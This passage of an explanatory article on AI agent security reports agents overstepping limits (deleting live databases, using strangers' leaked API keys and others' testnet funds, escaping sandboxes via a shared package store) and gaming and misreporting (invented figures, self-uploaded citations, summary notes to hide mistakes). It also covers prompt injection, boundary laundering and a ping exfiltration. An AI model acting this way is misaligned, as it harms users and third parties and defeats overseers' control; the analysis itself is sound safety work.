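Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that some of these attacks would defeat any model, however well trained. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The approval may be real, or an attacker may have invented it. If the agent can't check, the two cases look identical, so it must pay with the same probability p in both. It wrongly pays the attacker with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

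This proof applies only where the agent can't tell the two cases apart. More training would not help there, but the problem disappears if the agent can look up the approval in reliable company records. The researchers do not prove that every real agent will face such pairs of cases, though they expect them to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

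Edoardo Debenedetti, who led the work on AgentDojo, was also the lead author of *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that takes the other approach. Its system, CaMeL, does not depend on the model to recognise an attack. Suppose Ana asks her agent to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Based on Willison's explanation, CaMeL would handle this as follows:

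1. A "privileged" model sees Ana's request and a description of the tools, but not her email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which fetches the email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out the program, fetches the email.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model can only return a value in the format the program asked for, in this case an email address.
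4. The interpreter labels the address to show where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from untrusted data is labelled as untrusted too.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the rule for the sending tool. The rule might allow messages to addresses that Ana already trusts and require her approval for any other.

If the email contains an instruction to forward all of Ana's messages to a stranger, the instruction never reaches the privileged model. The program has no step for forwarding messages, and nothing in the email can add one. But an attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address for Bob. The DeepMind researchers pointed out this weakness in the two-model arrangement, which Willison had proposed in 2023, and added the labels and rules to deal with it.

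These labels hold the kind of information Tymshare's operating system lacked. CaMeL can use them to block a leak like EchoLeak, but only if someone has written a rule against sending private data to unapproved addresses.

CaMeL does not guarantee that an answer is correct. If Ana asks for a summary of hotel reviews, a planted instruction can still make the quarantined model write praise for one of the hotels. CaMeL would label the summary as untrusted, but the summary could mislead Ana anyway.

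### What CaMeL costs

An agent under CaMeL has to plan before it sees the data it will work with. An ordinary agent can open a file, find something unexpected and try something else, but CaMeL's privileged model has to plan for such cases in advance. It also needs a description of each tool's output format, which developers have to write first.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised ones. Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran CaMeL without any data-flow rules, so these losses come from separating the planning from the reading. Rules that block or delay actions would probably reduce task success further.

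On their version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that drop came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fable 5's rate fell from 1.5% to zero, and GPT-5.5's was already zero. For the strongest models, a developer would give up noticeable usefulness for almost no improvement on the benchmark. The main reason to use CaMeL with them is that its protection does not depend on which attacks the benchmark includes.

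CaMeL also takes significantly more time than defences that only filter text or add to the prompt, according to a comparison in *ToolFence* (2026). Somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and users have to approve the cases the rules do not settle, which they may again do by reflex. Willison says he still has trouble thinking through such policies after two decades in application security.

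By late 2026, researchers were extending CaMeL and using it as a baseline. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) discusses how companies could deploy it and recommends replacing its restricted Python with a simpler language that is easier to check. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that examines the whole program before it runs. This step can enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. It also avoids running a plan that would fail near the end. *CapLite* (2026) proposes a defence for agents built on small models and compares it with CaMeL and other systems.

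Some commercial products combine training with looser restrictions. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a model to assess proposed actions and also applies permission rules and offers an optional sandbox.

### When the request itself is not trustworthy

CaMeL's privileged model plans from the user's request, which it treats as genuine. Nikolaou and colleagues state that they trust the user's prompt, the developer's prompt and some of the tools. If someone takes over Ana's account and types a request, CaMeL will plan how to carry it out. The rules may still block particular actions, but the attacker no longer has to get planted instructions past the planner.

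The assumption can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarising some job applicants. One agent read the applicants' records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. A coordinating agent had the records summarised and put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages.

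CaMeL worked as designed in the first two agents, and neither changed its plan. But the messaging agent treated everything in the coordinator's request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user. Its privileged model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because the text loses its untrusted label when it passes from one agent to the next.

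Their solution separates the request from the data. The coordinator sends a plain instruction, such as "send the recipient the provided content", and passes the name and the summary through another channel that the messaging agent's planner can't read. The interpreter enforces the separation and keeps the labels attached. With this design, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models, and the extra loss in task success on AssetOpsBench averaged 3.2 points. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's original developers, also worked on this study, so it is not a fully independent test of the design.

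### The model as an unreliable component

CaMeL also relies on the privileged model to write a program that serves the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, argues that developers should drop this kind of trust altogether and treat the model as an operating system treats any program it runs. The model may request any action, but separate software called a reference monitor decides whether to allow it. The monitor must check every action that could affect something protected, and the model must be unable to bypass it.

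They accept that training helps, since a well-trained model requests fewer forbidden actions and the monitor has less to catch. But they want the system to stay secure even if the model has been fooled, has made a mistake or has aims of its own, which is also the requirement in AI control.

Because the rules are explicit, an engineer can see why the monitor refused an action and can tighten a rule without accidentally permitting something it used to forbid. Retraining a model gives no such assurance, as the SecAlign results suggest.

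Writing the rules is much harder. Claude Code used to require a person's approval for many of the commands that could send data to unknown places, but it allowed "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable, without approval. A researcher planted instructions in a code file that made the agent read secret keys and then ping a web address containing them. Looking up that address sent the keys to a server the researcher controlled. Few people would think of ping as a way to send data, and the rule missed it.

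An agent's rules have to change with each task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that having another model write them brings back the original weakness, because a model that writes or enforces the rules can also make mistakes or be fooled. The paper leaves open how to turn an instruction in ordinary language into rules that can be proved correct. It also acknowledges the objection that a sufficiently capable agent might find flaws in whatever is meant to confine it, and replies that such failures call for more complete enforcement.

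Even with perfect enforcement, the user would still have to trust the planner to some extent. Suppose the planner, a privileged model, has learned during training that tasks score well when they look finished. Ana asks it to book a hotel room, and it writes a program that never contacts the hotel but tells her the room is booked. No outsider has interfered, and the program contains no untrusted data. In Nikolaou and colleagues' version of CaMeL, any fixed text the planner writes into the program counts as trusted.

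A rule could require a booking reference from the hotel before the agent reports success, and their system can check for such missing steps. But somebody would have to think of that rule and a similar one for every other task the agent might pretend to finish. For actions that are clearly dangerous, such as large payments, a rule works whatever the model's reasons are. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* limits its argument to such prohibited actions and leaves to others the problem of removing deceptive behaviour from models.

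## A coding agent deletes a company's database

According to the AI Incident Database, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS on 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job for PocketOS, and no outsider had planted instructions for it to follow.

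Most of what is known comes from PocketOS's founder and from Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, and each had reasons to blame the other.

### The founder's account

The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a mismatched credential and decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage area on Railway's servers. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. It then deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands.

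PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete volumes, and that they would never have stored it if they had. The API did not ask for confirmation before deleting the volume, which held the live data and the recent backups. The newest backup PocketOS could find elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping these businesses reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

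Crane accuses Cursor of advertising protections that did not work, but thinks Railway's faults were worse because they affected all of its customers. He says every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it carries full rights. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* noted that some people on social media blamed Crane himself.

### Railway's account

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the API carried out the agent's request, as it would have for any program with a valid token. But he says Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token had the broadest access available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave people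 more access than they needed.

Crane may still have a point. Apart from OAuth permissions, which Railway designed for outside apps, the options Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, not which operations it allows. If PocketOS needed to manage domains in its live system, a token limited to that system might still have been able to delete its data.

The two also disagree about the backups. Crane, quoting Railway's documentation, says that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made them look unavailable to the customer, but that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It later did, apparently in full, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire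 database* (2026).

Before the PocketOS case, Railway's customers could undo a deletion for 48 hours if they made it through the website's dashboard, but a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained this difference to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API and began delaying the deletion of backups.

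### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had "guessed" that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, had not checked this or read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treats this as an admission on the record. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, called the explanation "revealing" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* was more cautious because some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

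Caution is sensible when an agent explains its actions, because it answers "why did you do that?" through the same loop that produces its other outputs, using the record of the session. That record may include notes the model wrote before it acted, but not the internal computation that led to the deletion. The model may therefore be working out a plausible motive afterwards, as a stranger reading the same log would. A user who asks the question also implies that the agent did something wrong, and a model trained to satisfy users is likely to apologize to an angry user.

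Some of the confession can be checked without trusting the agent. A full log would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation and whether anyone had asked for a deletion. Crane says the rules it cited are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. But the main rule it quoted forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user requests them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent confessed to breaking a rule that, read literally, did not cover the deletion. Its claim that it "guessed" is harder to check, because it concerns what the model took to be true just before the deletion.

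In July 2025, an agent from Replit, another coding company, also gave a doubtful explanation after it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. It told its user, Jason Lemkin, that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. People often explain their mistakes that way, so a model could produce the phrase whether or not anything like panic had occurred.

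In another case, the journalist Jason Aten asked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, how it knew about a private conversation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, Muse said it had seen only notifications and could not read his chat history. Aten then found that it was copying his message database and had reached row 187,462. Meta says Muse can read messages only if the user enables this, and Aten says he did not. Muse's explanation conflicts with what Aten found, regardless of who is right about the permission.

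### Muse and the "Allow Always" option

In another case involving Muse, the user granted a permission without realising how broad it was. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer and sent him Robb's home address. The buyer arrived that night with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside. He got an automatic reply, "yep I'm here!", but Robb was not there and knew nothing about the sale. The buyer left after about 20 minutes.

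Robb's screenshots, described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, show that he had listed the keyboard for CA$15. Mint's report that Muse accepted a $600 offer for it is therefore doubtful.

Robb had entered his address as the pickup location. When Muse asked for permission to handle his Marketplace messages, he chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time", expecting it to still check with him before accepting an offer. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he learned after reviewing the activity with Meta that his permission covered a reply template containing the address. Meta found "no breach of privacy controls", though Robb says the company plans to make the prompt clearer.

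Muse itself gave Robb a harsher explanation, "I never asked for consent," according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*. Muse had asked Robb for permission to send replies, and he had given it, but it had not asked specifically about putting his address in them.

Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) states that Muse needs fresh approval for every purchase, while users can authorise other tasks in advance. Meta's executives share South's concern about people approving requests by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). "Allow Always" avoids this, but the user has to foresee everything the agent might later do with the permission.

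The case is mainly a permission failure. A rule requiring Muse to ask before sending a home address to a stranger would have prevented the visit and barely slowed the sale. Better aims might not have prevented the visit, because an assistant that aimed only to do what Robb wanted could reasonably have assumed that a pickup address was meant for buyers. It should still have checked that he was home before saying so in a reply.

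The permission explains less of Muse's other actions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse suggested to a buyer interested in another item that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error Meta acknowledged. Robb also says that after he told Muse to stop giving out his address, it gave the address to five friends who were testing it for him. Muse may have disregarded his instruction, or the automatic replies may have kept running without taking it into account.

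### Deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, several users of OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had deleted their data without asking. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup, said he had lost almost all the files on his Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos said he had lost a whole production database. Another developer, Joey Kudish, lost some files but had backups. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) cautions that such reports are not statistically reliable evidence against the model, since many other factors can affect how an AI system behaves.

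OpenAI had described this tendency two weeks before the release in the model's system card, which reports how the developer tested the model. *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, quotes the passage. OpenAI attributes misalignment in coding work largely to the model being too eager to finish the task and assuming that any action is allowed unless clearly forbidden, which is the opposite of the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

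In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software) named 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, which stopped programs that were running on them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. In another example, Sol searched for credentials and used some that the user had not authorised, as other agents have done. OpenAI expected destructive actions to be rare, but found Sol more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended.

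### Error, carelessness or disregard

A deletion like the one at PocketOS has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have made an honest error about what the volume contained. It may have been careless and skipped an easy check. Or it may have known that an instruction forbade the deletion and gone ahead anyway. The result is the same in each case, so investigators have to rely on experiments and the record of what the agent read and wrote beforehand. Researchers could restart the agent from the moment before the deletion, using a harmless copy of the system, and change one detail at a time. They could do this many times, because a model's output varies between runs.

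| Explanation | Evidence in the record before the deletion | Evidence from restarting the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error | It had good reason to think the volume held only test data, such as a misleading label. | It stops deleting the volume once the label is correct. |
| Carelessness | It had signs that it did not know what the volume held, and could have checked. | It often deletes without checking, but leaves the volume alone if told that the data is live. |
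| Disregard | It noted that a rule forbade the deletion or that the owner would object. | It sometimes deletes the volume even when told plainly not to delete any. |

Nobody appears to have published such a record or experiment for PocketOS. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when Railway recovered the data. Carelessness seems the most likely explanation. Crane says the agent took a token from an unrelated file and, without asking him, used it for a deletion nobody had requested. Nothing outside the confession suggests that the agent knew the data was live. It is also unclear whether the agent recognised a rule against deleting volumes. Overreach has to be knowing, so this case does not clearly count as overreach.

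A model that shared Crane's aims would probably have avoided the loss. Unlike Copilot, this agent had no attacker deceiving it, and it could easily have asked him first. Someone who cares about a company's data will usually check before permanently deleting any of it. But well-meaning programmers sometimes delete live databases too, so this conclusion is less certain than it would be if the agent had knowingly broken a rule.

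Either of two permission rules would probably also have prevented the deletion. The staging task did not need the domain token, so PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent could not read it. Railway could have applied its 48-hour delay to the API, as it already did to the dashboard.

### Was the token the whole problem?

Guccione described the case to ITPro as "an access control failure", and Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point said each agent should have its own account with only the access it needs. Crane also wants limits in the API and the token system, because he considers instructions to a model "advisory, not enforcing". Such limits would also stop a faulty script with the same token.

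However, an ordinary script would not have searched through files for a token and found a new use for it. The token had been on the machine without causing harm until the agent looked for one. Abdelwahab also attributes the deletion partly to the agent, saying it considered the deletion a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

Narrower tokens also help less when the task itself requires a dangerous permission. Sol's user wanted machines deleted, so Sol needed permission to delete them. Limiting that permission to machines 1, 2 and 3 would have protected the others, but someone would have to create a new permission for each request. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reported that Railway's built-in agent deleted the database and set up an empty one after being asked to analyse a connection error. Nobody has publicly confirmed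 this report. If it is accurate, the agent used access that Railway had deliberately given it, and the review that Abdelwahab says all its destructive operations go through did not prevent the loss.

The broad token and the missing delay explain why one request could do so much damage at PocketOS, but not why the agent made it. It is reasonable to suspect a fault in the model's disposition, but one deletion in an unknown number of sessions can't show how strongly the model tends to act this way. OpenAI's comparison of Sol with GPT-5.5 is better evidence because it describes how a model tends to behave. Such a tendency matters most for actions no one can reverse. Railway can now hold a deleted volume for 48 hours, but Meta could not take back Robb's address once the buyer had read it.

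## Agents that used access nobody gave them

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used PocketOS's own token, but other agents have used credentials belonging to people unconnected to their task. OpenAI described one such case on 16 September 2026, when it disclosed six incidents of misalignment and a new procedure for reporting them. In *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) take the incidents as a sign that the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was not a one-off.

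### A stranger's API key

*Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was given a routine question about earnings figures in a California county. The model tried to sign up for disposable email accounts and searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for leaked API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a service gives to a registered user, whose programs send it with each request. Programmers sometimes publish a key by accident with their code, and anyone who copies it can make requests in the owner's name.

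The model found an exposed key and used it without authorisation. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made some up. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports that the model presented them as data from the requested source.

The model was looking for keys that other people had leaked and for disposable email addresses, presumably to register somewhere. Both suggest it recognised that it needed an account and did not have one. A model that came across a key by chance might instead take it for a sample that anyone may use, since some services publish such keys. The invented figures are easier to judge because the model had just failed to get the data, so it had every reason to know that its numbers did not come from the source it named.

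A week before OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that an outside researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, had discovered similar behaviour. He found that OpenAI's agents were searching the web for exposed keys and using them to download data from an FBI crime-statistics site. One key came from an obscure GitHub page. The FBI site publishes crime figures, so the agents probably obtained nothing secret, but like the other model, they had no right to use the keys they found.

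### Uploading a file in order to cite it

Another unreleased model had to give the IDs and names of lakes larger than five square kilometres. It found the correct answer by running Python code, but the instructions called for a browser citation, which a result from its own code could not provide. So the model uploaded its file to the internet without asking the user, and cited that.

Anyone who followed the citation to check the answer would have found only the model's own file. The model followed the wording of the instruction but not its purpose, which is reward hacking if its training rewarded it for including a citation. The file was a harmless list of lakes, but an agent that behaves the same way could publish a client's accounts. The EchoLeak attack required an elaborate email to get data out of a company, but this agent published a file without any attacker.

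The model did not need anyone's password for this, because many file-hosting services accept uploads from anybody. Fried and Sabin also mention a second case, in which a model uploaded an image so that it could use an outside image search. They date the two uploads to October and January.

### The other four cases

Two of the remaining cases involve summaries that models write for themselves. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session nears the limit, the model summarises its work and continues from the summary. An instruction it writes in the summary can then influence it much as an instruction planted in an email can.

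- An unreleased model from the GPT-6 Astra family put instructions unrelated to its task into 27 summaries, including some to disregard its normal constraints. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, quotes one in which the model called itself "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots".
- While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, many instances of the model wrote instructions to conceal mistakes from the user. Some of these told it to invent missing historical data or to hide mismatches between versions of a source.
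- Models in separate training exercises used OpenAI's internal software repository as a message board while they looked for missing input files, which they never recovered. In an earlier incident, a model uploaded test files to a repository while trying to get around network restrictions.
- Agents working together on one task could not open each other's files, so they passed a workbook through public file-hosting sites. Their instructions had told them to use only local files.

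The "freed" passage resembles the prompts people write to make chatbots drop their rules. The model may have been reproducing a familiar kind of text, so the passage is weak evidence about its aims. The notes from Sol's training are more worrying because they concern the work the model was doing and include instructions to deceive the person it was working for.

All six cases involved unreleased models or training runs, according to Constantin. This limits the harm these agents could do to customers, but not to outsiders, since an agent in training can use a key on GitHub just as a released one can.

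### What one agent wrote before it spent someone else's funds

An agent overreaches only if it knows it is going beyond its scope, and outsiders can rarely tell what an agent knew. OpenAI later published a report on a case with unusually direct evidence of this. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* describes how a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had to install programs on Sepolia, a test network for software that uses the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Installing them requires a fee in Sepolia's currency, which has no monetary value. Nobody had given the agent any of this currency or allowed it to use anyone else's.

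The agent wrote a script that tried recovery phrases commonly used by developers. A recovery phrase is a list of words that gives anyone who knows it full control of an account. The script found 362 addresses, and one held enough to pay the fee.

Before paying, the model noted that the account's key was public and that the "funds could be stolen anytime". It then considered whether using them was ethical, reasoned that they were "effectively abandoned" and worthless anyway, and went ahead. Its final message reported the work as done but did not mention where the fee came from.

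This is a fairly clear case of overreach, because the agent recognised that it might not have a right to the funds and decided that it did when it could have asked. Tom's Hardware suggests that the agent probably did not realise it was going rogue, because it knew it was in a test environment. The low stakes do make its reasoning more understandable, and a human programmer might have done the same. The model wrote these notes before it acted, so they are better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession, although written reasoning can still leave out part of what led to a decision.

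### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, has collected cases like these in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The collection includes only incidents in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. The June 2026 version, which predates OpenAI's September disclosure, lists 44.

METR rates each incident on two scales:

- **Overreach** is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope.
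- **Deception** is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. The model Claude Opus 4.7 then scores each incident within its tier, rating overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7 itself, so any bias in its own favour could affect their scores, but only within a tier.

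By these definitions, the model that answered the earnings question overreached when it used the key and deceived the user when it invented the figures. In METR's catalogue, 25 of the 44 incidents have elements of both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But the catalogue can only include incidents that somebody noticed, so it would probably be missing any case where an agent successfully erased its traces. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

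It also marks the incidents that came close in severity to what an agent would need for a minimal "rogue deployment", in which an agent runs without its developer's permission. Writing before the Hugging Face break-in, METR thought that keeping such a deployment going against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the agents' observed abilities.

### Why the catalogue gives no rate

Of the 44 incidents, METR found 18 in its own tests of what models can do. Another 21 came from Anthropic's recent system cards, 13 of them about a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three came from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It also left out most of the more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, keeping those that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

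The number of incidents in such a catalogue depends on four things:

C = N × r × d × p

Here C is the number of incidents in the catalogue, and N is the number of sessions in which agents could have misbehaved. The rate we want to know is r, the share of those sessions in which they did. Somebody notices a share d of those incidents, and a share p of the noticed incidents end up in the catalogue.

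We know only that METR's catalogue contains 44 incidents. Suppose they came from 10 million sessions. If METR had included every incident, the rate would be 4.4 per million sessions. If people noticed only one incident in 100 and METR included one in 10 of those, the rate would be a thousand times higher, or about one session in 227. The catalogue is equally consistent with both rates. It also doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave more than others, because a company that describes its incidents in detail will appear more often.

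Developers can take months to notice an incident. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates OpenAI's discovery of the lake upload to 25 May 2026, at least three months after it happened. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later.

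OpenAI warned that its six cases do not show how often misalignment occurs, but it did give a frequency for one of them. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, notes about hiding mistakes or inventing data appeared in roughly 2% of Sol's summaries and a much smaller share of GPT-6 Astra's. The 2% figure is more informative than a count of incidents because we know it is a share of Sol's summaries.

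Even so, the share of sessions with such a note may differ from the share of summaries with one. If long sessions had 10 summaries each, and each summary independently had a 2% chance of containing such a note, about 18% of those sessions would contain at least one. If the model tended to copy a note from one summary into the next, the notes would be concentrated in fewer sessions.

### Whose permission and whose aims?

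The person who asked about earnings could have done little to protect the key's owner. A user's permission settings cover the user's own accounts and the tools the agent may use. If Ana cancelled every token she had given her agent, it could still copy a key from a public web page. She could prevent that by turning off its web access, but then it could not look up the figures.

OpenAI, which ran the agent, could have restricted it further, for example by sending all its web traffic through a program that let it read pages but blocked it from uploading files, opening accounts or using keys that OpenAI had not supplied. OpenAI had reason to write such rules in advance, since people were leaking and stealing keys long before agents existed. The ban on uploads would have been simple to enforce and would have kept the lake file and the workbook off public sites. The ban on unfamiliar keys would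 have been harder to enforce, because some services accept a key as part of an ordinary web address, where the program would have to recognise it.

The key's owner could have kept it out of public code, and the service that issued it could have cancelled it once it leaked. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a project that looks for exposed keys and aims to get technology companies to accept reports of them automatically. KeyDrop is working with Google, OpenAI and Stripe, but Amazon, Microsoft, GitLab and PayPal still require researchers to report keys by email. A company may also delay cancelling a reported key because a customer's live product may depend on it. An agent could therefore find and use a key that its issuer already knows has leaked.

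Fried and Sabin write that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, partly agrees. He told them the causes were both gaps in OpenAI's controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. The experts are probably right about the uploads, but no limit on access would have prevented the invented figures, because a model that can answer a question can also make up the answer.

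Better aims would have prevented that. Someone who asks for earnings figures wants real ones, and a model with the same aim would have reported that it could not find them.

Whether a model would leave the key alone depends on whose aims it shares. A user in a hurry might not care whose key the agent used, and a model that cared only about what this user wanted might use it. Similarly, an employee who borrows a stranger's library card to finish a report for the boss may be entirely loyal to the boss. Many users would object if they understood what the agent was doing, and OpenAI classes such use as misalignment. But a model would reliably leave the key alone only if it also respected the rights of people it does not work for.

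### How a stranger's key differs from a misused token

The table compares the key on GitHub with the token that the PocketOS agent misused.

| | PocketOS's token | The key on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned it | The agent's principal | A stranger |
| Who could restrict or cancel it | PocketOS and Railway | The stranger and the service that issued it |
| Who could suffer from its misuse | PocketOS and its customers | The stranger and the service, as well as the user |
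| Whose request it looked like to the service | PocketOS's | The stranger's |

Least privilege would have helped PocketOS, but it has no effect on rights that an agent picks up elsewhere.

The confused deputy does not fit this case either. Tymshare had given its compiler permission to write to the billing file, but nobody had given OpenAI's model permission to use the key, and no outsider tricked it into using it. Hardy's preferred remedy, the capability, depends on tickets that nobody can forge. An API key is only a string of characters, and many services treat anyone who sends it as its owner. A service can reduce this risk by tying each key to particular computers so that copies don't work elsewhere, but the agent's user does not control whether it does.

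The misuse is also harder to detect. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway could see which customer's token had been used, and that customer knew it had not wanted the deletion. When an agent uses a copied key, the service may see only an ordinary request from a registered user. The key's owner might eventually notice an unexpected bill or unfamiliar activity, but would have no obvious way to trace it to an agent. The clearest evidence is the agent's own log, which records it searching for the key and then using it. In this case, OpenAI held that log.

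## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent has to use a known flaw in a program to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking and relied on the sandboxes to prevent harm. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, and the agents in them were not supposed to communicate with each other.

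The agents needed to install software, which they got from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory could reach the internet, and many agents used the same copy of it at once.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

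### From a missing file to a message board

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the agents' message board to training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open without internet access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent that was missing a protein database file left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. OpenAI had given them a shared credential that let them write files, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

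By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to help find a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and some cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym made themselves administrators of Artifactory. A security alert the next day led OpenAI's staff to the test, where they saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

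The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July. Investigators then found that agents had taken it over. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not realise that the message board existed or how significant it was. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

### The attack

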